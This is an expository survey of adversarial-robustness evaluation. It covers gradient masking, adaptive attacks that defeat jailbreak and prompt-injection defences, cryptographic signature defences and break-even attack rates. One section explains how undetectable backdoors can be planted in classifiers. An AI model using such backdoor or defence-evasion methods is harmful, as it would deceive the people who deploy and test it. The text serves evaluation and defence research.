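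Gradient masking can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained on voting data with two classes. The networks were often so confident that the computer rounded their outputs to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient zero. Standard attacks would have made these networks look robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists signs that can reveal masking:

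- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds errors where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful, or an attack with no limit on the radius still fails on some images.

If an attack with more information, more steps or more freedom to change the input does no better than one with less, it must be searching badly. This did not happen with information or steps on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, where attacks were more successful with full access to the network and with more steps.

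A test can also replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images, and the attack worked about as well as before. The real gradient had therefore not helped the attack, and the defence's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. A defence can have both masking and real robustness. In another compression defence, making the reconstructed images more realistic raised accuracy under attack from 7.68% to 19.22% at a radius of 4/255. The paper attributes this gain to real robustness because the amount of masking seemed to stay the same.

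Masking was common among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks defeated six completely and one partly. Without the adversarial training that some designers had added, four of the six were left with 0% accuracy and the other two with 5% and 9%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which did not rely on masking, kept 47%.

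Newer defences for language models have done little better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that modify the prompt, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

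Gradient masking only partly explains these results. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable even without a defence, because text changes in steps and a small change in wording can have a large effect. A failed gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Withstanding a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence, because a defence can block a known list of prompts without making other prompts less effective.

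Adaptive attacks are not always stronger than non-adaptive ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared adaptive and non-adaptive versions of three attacks against eight defences. The non-adaptive version did better in eight of the 24 combinations, so a tester who ran only the adaptive attacks would have underestimated the risk in a third of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power and did not try to measure how much work each defence added for an attacker. A defence that fails their test might still stop an attacker with little time or money. They accept that computational difficulty can provide security, as it does in cryptography, but not if a day on a cluster of graphics processors is enough to overcome it.

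### Security that depends on limited computation

An attacker who can try every possibility can always find a short encryption key, so cryptographers require only that the search be infeasible. If the best attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a computer that performs a trillion steps a second would need about 10¹⁹ years.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could be secure because attacks on it take too much computation to find, and they built one using digital signatures. A sender signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, no known efficient method can create a valid signature for a new message.

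One construction starts with any task on which a classifier is accurate but easy to fool with small changes, and adds a short signature to each input. The new classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures and otherwise answers as before. An attacker can still find a small change that would fool the original classifier, but the altered input then needs a new valid signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked. When the attacker's computing power is limited, the classifier's error rate under attack stays at about its ordinary error rate.

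This version needs a public key that the learner could not work out from examples alone, so Garg and colleagues give every input its own pair of keys and include the public key in the input. They encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it with an attacker's own key would require more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

They also constructed a classifier that must always answer. With two classes, its error rate under attack is close to zero if the attacker's computing power is limited and about one half if it is unlimited. They proved that such a gap can exist only if some problems are hard to solve on average even though their solutions are easy to check.

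The construction shows more clearly than any experiment could that the difficulty of finding errors is separate from their number, because the errors remain and are still close to the original inputs. But it works by checking that nobody has altered the input, and the classifier recognises altered images no better than before. A photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it carries no signature from the sign's maker. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image recognition can have this kind of security. The signature also does not stop an attacker from reusing an unaltered input that the classifier already gets wrong.

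### Planted faults that no efficient test can find

Someone who wants to hide a fault can use the same mathematics. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. The company could then sell applicants a small change that guarantees approval, such as different last digits in the requested amount.

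One version makes an existing classifier check whether part of each input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the backdoor determines the output, and otherwise the classifier works normally. Random inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the bank would find the same accuracy with and without the backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Seeing altered applications does not help anyone alter a new one. But someone who examined the classifier's parameters might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it.

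Another version of the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The company follows the training procedure exactly but chooses the random numbers so that they contain a secret direction. Adding a small shift in that direction, the key, to any input reverses every feature the network calculates, which reverses its answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. This backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees both an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it on other inputs.

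The results limit what a robustness test can do. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and a dishonest trainer makes a version that can be fooled on every input but that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest one. An efficient test that never approves the fragile classifier must then also reject the robust one, or at least fail to certify it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also examine ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. They show how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient updates don't change it, so further training may not work. Averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But if the company knows how much noise the bank will use, it can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The bank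 could instead require proof that the company trained the model correctly, including that the random numbers were really random. This is harder if the company also designs the training method.

These faults are deliberate, and the fully hidden version applies only to networks with one hidden layer. The proofs give no reason to think that ordinary training produces errors this hard to find. Attackers have usually found errors in image classifiers and language models with far less work than it takes to break a cryptographic code.

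### When testers miss what attackers find

A developer who makes failures harder for attackers to find may also make them harder for testers to find. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million random attempts. A team that makes 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of seeing it before release. If users then make a million attempts, there is a 63% chance that someone will encounter it. If the failure instead occurred once in 1,000 attempts, the team would almost certainly find it before release and could fix it.

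Testers can make up for having fewer attempts than attackers if they have information that attackers lack. A developer can use the model's parameters, its internal activity or the exact probability of a harmful answer, while an outside attacker may see only the text. Jones and colleagues used such probabilities to measure risks that ordinary sampling would rarely have shown. Searching directly for the worst input also helps, though the researchers point out that it can miss a failure or find one so rare that no user would trigger it.

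Gradient masking can remove the developer's advantage over an outside attacker. The developer's white-box test relies on the gradient, so it finds nothing, while the attacker can use an image that fools another model. When a model has a planted backdoor, the company that trained it has the key but the customer's testers do not. The signature defence of Garg and colleagues is safer in this respect, because the developer can turn off the signature check and test the underlying classifier for errors in the usual way.

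## Choosing between models when the measures disagree

A developer usually has to deploy one model, even if one candidate is more accurate on ordinary inputs and another is harder to attack. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow suggests comparing candidates on a test set with the same share of attacks the developer expects in use.

### The attack rate at which a defence pays off

Suppose a share π of inputs are hostile, meaning that an attacker has altered them to cause a mistake. For a model with standard accuracy S and robust accuracy R,

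expected accuracy = (1 − π)·S + π·R

Let model 1 be undefended and model 2 robust, so that S₁ is greater than S₂ and R₂ is greater than R₁. Choosing model 2 loses S₁ − S₂ on ordinary inputs and gains R₂ − R₁ on hostile ones. The two models are equally good when

(1 − π)·(S₁ − S₂) = π·(R₂ − R₁)

Solving for π gives the break-even attack rate:

π* = (S₁ − S₂) / [ (S₁ − S₂) + (R₂ − R₁) ]

The robust model is right more often when the share of inputs that are attacks exceeds π*. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues (87.14% standard, 44.04% robust) is right more often than it only if more than 14.8% of inputs are attacks. For the 2024 record network (93.68% standard, 73.71% robust), the break-even rate is 1.5%. That rate rises to 7.9% if the record network is instead compared with an undefended network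 that labels every ordinary image correctly.

Goodfellow's own example uses ImageNet and a defence called adversarial logit pairing (ALP). Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a network on a mixture of clean and altered images and added a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty grows with the difference between the logits (the scores a network computes before the softmax) for a clean image and its altered version, so the network learns to respond to both in the same way.

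They reported that ALP kept 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for training on the same kind of mixture without the penalty and 0.7% for ordinary training. ALP's standard accuracy was 72%. Goodfellow calculated that ALP would beat the undefended model only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. This threshold implies that the undefended model's standard accuracy was about 74.1%.

The model trained on the mixture without the penalty was not the best choice at any attack rate, although its standard accuracy was higher than ALP's. When expected accuracy is plotted against π, each model's results form a straight line, and this model's line was always below at least one of the others. To be the best choice at some attack rate, it would have needed a standard accuracy above about 73.8%, almost as high as the undefended model's.

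### How stronger attacks changed the answer

Goodfellow warned that the robust accuracies were upper estimates and that a better attack could change the comparison. Soon afterwards, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) published a better attack in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten attack steps. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps at the same radius, 16/255. ALP's accuracy fell to 0.6% under attacks aimed at a particular wrong label, which is how the original paper had tested it, and to 0.1% under attacks that could produce any wrong label.

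Engstrom and colleagues also put the undefended network's accuracy at roughly zero. If it was exactly zero, and the other figures still hold, the break-even rate rises from 7.1% to 2.1/(2.1 + 0.6), or 78%. If it was 0.7%, as in the original tests, ALP is worse on both kinds of input and no attack rate would justify choosing it. A difference of less than one percentage point in the undefended network's measured accuracy therefore determines whether a break-even rate exists.

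The comparison has another weakness. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the published results came from models they had not released. The attack therefore proves that the released model is fragile, but not that the published 27.9% was wrong.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) compares defended and undefended networks of the same design under the same attacks. It also tests logit squeezing, a method from the ALP paper that penalises large logits and needs much less computation. The weak attack in the table is one run of PGD with common settings. The strong one uses more and larger steps and many random starting points. The last two columns give the break-even rates calculated from the accuracies. All figures are percentages.

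| Dataset and training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy, weak attack | Accuracy, strong attack | Break-even, weak attack | Break-even, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| MNIST, ALP | 98.3 | 97.2 | 89.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 83.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 43 |
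| CIFAR-10, ALP | 70.4 | 21.8 | 10.5 | 37 | 55 |

Suppose a developer expects 10% of inputs to the CIFAR-10 networks to be attacks. Logit squeezing raises expected accuracy from 74.7% to 76.2% when measured with the weak attack, but lowers it to 73.7% when measured with the strong one. The undefended networks already have zero accuracy under attack, so an even stronger attack could only raise these break-even rates.

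ALP held up better than logit squeezing, and its break-even rate on MNIST hardly changed. But Mosbach and colleagues found that ALP improved on adversarial training by much less than the original paper had claimed, and they could not rule out that even this gain came from making attacks harder to run. The CIFAR-10 radius here, 16/255, is twice the usual one, which is partly why the robust accuracies are so low.

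### Unequal costs and changing attack rates

The formula counts every error equally, as Goodfellow acknowledges. If a successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even rate becomes

π* = (S₁ − S₂) / [ (S₁ − S₂) + k·(R₂ − R₁) ]

For the network of Mądry and colleagues, π* falls from 14.8% to 1.7% if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, and rises to 63% if it does a tenth as much. A face lock on a bank vault and a filter that sorts holiday photographs could therefore need different models even at the same attack rate.

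A single k is still a simplification, because the harm depends on which wrong answer the model gives. Gilmer and colleagues treat answers as either right or wrong, but mention an older framework in which the attacker and defender each rate how bad every possible label would be for them on every input. The two sets of ratings need not be opposites. A spammer gains nothing when a filter blocks a genuine job offer, though the person waiting for it may lose a great deal. Robust accuracy assumes an attack that produces as many errors as possible, which may therefore be quite different from one that a real attacker would find profitable.

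Average costs are also hard to estimate when a few failures cause most of the harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost $1 each and the other costs $10,000. The average is about $101, but a test that produced 50 failures would have a 60% chance of including only $1 failures, in which case the estimated average would be $1.

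The attack rate may also depend on the model. Goodfellow notes in passing that attackers may target more vulnerable models more often. To see how much this could matter, suppose the attack rate is proportional to the share of attacks that succeed, so that

π = a·(1 − R)

where a is the rate that a model with no robust accuracy would attract. The ordinary network on RobustBench would face attacks at rate a, and the network of Mądry and colleagues at 0.56a. The robust network then pays off once a exceeds 10.8%, instead of 14.8%. Even if it deterred every attack, it would pay off only above 8.1%, because it still makes more ordinary mistakes.

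The formula fails when attackers find one mistake and keep resending it. Both models are then wrong on nearly every hostile input, so R₁ and R₂ are effectively zero, and the formula favours whichever model has the higher standard accuracy. The relevant difference between the models is how long the attacker took to find a mistake in each, which expected accuracy doesn't measure.

### Two models with the same accuracy

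Two invented models, D and E, are each right on 95% of 10,000 ordinary inputs. Each gives high confidence to 9,000 answers and low confidence to the other 1,000, on which it can abstain. Of the 500 errors each model makes, 360 of model D's have high confidence, compared with 45 of model E's. Model D is harder to fool with small changes to an input, and it is also fooled by fewer of the inputs that fool other models.

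| Property | Measure | Model D | Model E | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to errors | Robust accuracy at a fixed radius | 60% | 20% | Larger or different changes, and attackers who choose the starting input |
| Confidence on errors | AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an error | 0.59 | 0.93 | Attacks that change the confidence itself |
| Coverage | Share of answers that are wrong at 90% coverage | 4% | 0.5% | Inputs an attacker selects, and the cost of abstaining |
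| Attempts needed | Average number of ordinary inputs before a high-confidence error | 28 | 222 | Better search methods, and searches on a private copy |
| Repeatability | High-confidence error rate over 10,000 inputs if the attacker repeats the first such error | 99.7% | 97.8% | Cases where one success is enough |
| Transfer | Share of inputs fooling a chosen substitute that also fool the model | 10% | 40% | Attackers with a better substitute, or several |

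If the system must always answer and attackers can alter images slightly, model D is better at any attack rate above zero. At a 10% attack rate, its expected accuracy is 91.5%, compared with 87.5% for model E. Model D is also better against an attacker who has no access to the target and must prepare inputs on a substitute. On average, that attacker needs 10 prepared inputs to fool model D and 2.5 to fool model E.

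Model E is better if the system can pass doubtful inputs to a person and attackers can send only ordinary, unaltered inputs. An attacker who can make 50 attempts before the service closes the account has an 84% chance of getting a high-confidence error from model D and a 20% chance from model E. Both models pass the same number of ordinary inputs to people, so choosing model E doesn't give them extra work.

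Neither model is safe from an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts and repeat whatever works. The difference between 99.7% and 97.8% is too small to justify choosing one model over the other. The defender would do better to limit queries or change the model regularly.

Averaging the six rows into one score would hide these differences. A defender first needs to know what the attacker can do, because that determines which rows matter. The figures also interact. If attackers could alter images to raise model E's confidence in its errors, its advantage in the second, third and fourth rows could disappear, and a reader couldn't see that risk from those rows.

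### Testing whether a safety measure tracks capability

A measure may also add little to what a developer already knows. If models always ranked in the same order on robustness as on general ability, a separate robustness test would hardly help anyone choose between them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for this overlap in dozens of models. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

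For language models, they took scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and they used it as each model's capability score. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

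They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety measure, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated Spearman's correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 100% and opposite orders give −100%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of two American university entrance tests. They count anything below 40% as low.

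| Safety measure | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|
| ANLI: language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5 |
| AdvGLUE: language tasks with misleading changes to the text | 65.5 |
| Jailbreak prompts that people wrote | −31.4 |
| Jailbreaks that a language model wrote (TAP) | −42.8 |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients (GCG) | −28.4 |
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that earlier models found hard | 97.9 |
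| PGD on ImageNet, radius 8/255 | −41.8 |
| Calibration of language models, Brier score | 95.5 |
| Calibration of language models, root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1 |

Whether more capable models are also more robust therefore depends on how robustness is measured. More capable image classifiers do better on photographs that fooled earlier models, but among 63 adversarially trained classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to be weaker under PGD attacks. AdvGLUE's changes to the text made little difference to the correlation with capability, which was 61.7% for scores on the unaltered tasks.

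Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed sets of adversarial inputs may track capability more closely than attacks built against the model under test do. This fits the results for ANLI, ImageNet-A and PGD, but not those for the jailbreaks, which were also fixed sets developed on other models. The jailbreak results may differ because those tests measure whether a model refuses, not whether it can find the right answer. A weak model may also pass such a test because it cannot do what the attacker wants.

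The calibration results have a clearer cause. For a score that compares each answer's confidence c with whether the answer was right,

Brier score = E[ (accuracy at confidence c − c)² ] + E[ accuracy at c × (1 − accuracy at c) ]

The first term of the Brier score is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence scores 0.21. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference comes from accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on one model, but call it misleading for comparing different models.

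### Objections to the correlation test

A low correlation does not make a measure useful, as Ren and colleagues say. Random numbers would have a low correlation too. In the earlier calibration example, the calibration error they prefer is zero for both models, although only model B's confidence helps to catch errors. Model B does at least have the better Brier score.

A property can still matter when it correlates highly with general capability. Ren and colleagues infer from a high correlation that the property will probably improve as models do, so researchers should spend their effort on problems that will persist. But a developer choosing between two models today needs to know which one makes fewer dangerous mistakes, and two equally capable models can differ on this even when the correlation is 80%.

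As with prompt injection, developers' choices affect correlations across models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, compared models from the same organisation. The correlation between capability and safety was positive for some organisations and negative for others, and averaged near zero. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who had made them.

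The audit also shows how much the result depends on which models are in the sample. The correlation between capability and its misalignment measure was −0.45 for the original 21 models but +0.07 for 19 newer ones. In one jailbreak test, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could not rank half of them.

Ren and colleagues also had a small sample, of 26 models. At that size, a correlation of −31.4% is compatible with a true value from about −63% to +8%, and the range should be wider because some of the models are related. The 81.5% correlation for ANLI is much more secure, with a range of about 62% to 91%. The evidence that some "robustness" tests mostly measure capability is therefore stronger than the evidence that jailbreak resistance falls as capability rises.

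*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, also concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated. It reports that safety fine-tuning reduced vulnerability substantially more than expected from general scaling.

### Reliability reported separately from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability directly instead of correlating one test with another. They ran 15 models released over about two years on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Their twelve measures covered consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested robustness to rephrased instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools, but did not test deliberate attacks.

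Their measure of outcome consistency shows what accuracy can hide. They ran each task five times and calculated the share of successes, p. The score is the average of

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent with an even chance on every task scores close to 0 over many runs, although both have 50% accuracy.

Overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose substantially. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Models generally got better at assigning lower confidence to failures than to successes on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at this. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

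The measures are less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend. Their overall score measures predictability with the Brier score, which Ren and colleagues found closely tracks accuracy. An agent that always succeeded would also have perfect outcome consistency. Both effects should have raised the overall score as models became more accurate, so its small improvement is, if anything, more striking. But Rabanser and colleagues measured that improvement on two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each.

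They keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. Their safety score is

1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

The score combines how often an agent commits violations with how severe they are, where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. It can hide severe violations, since an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs and one that commits the most severe kind in 1% both score 0.99. A developer would have to look at frequency and severity separately.

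Reliability and security can also call for opposite behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent higher on consistency when it gives the same result every time, so an agent that always fails a particular task gets the highest consistency score on it. Goodfellow considers a model easier to exploit if it always makes the same mistake on the same input. That regularity helps a user who wants to know in advance which tasks not to give the agent, but it also helps an attacker who wants a failure to reuse.
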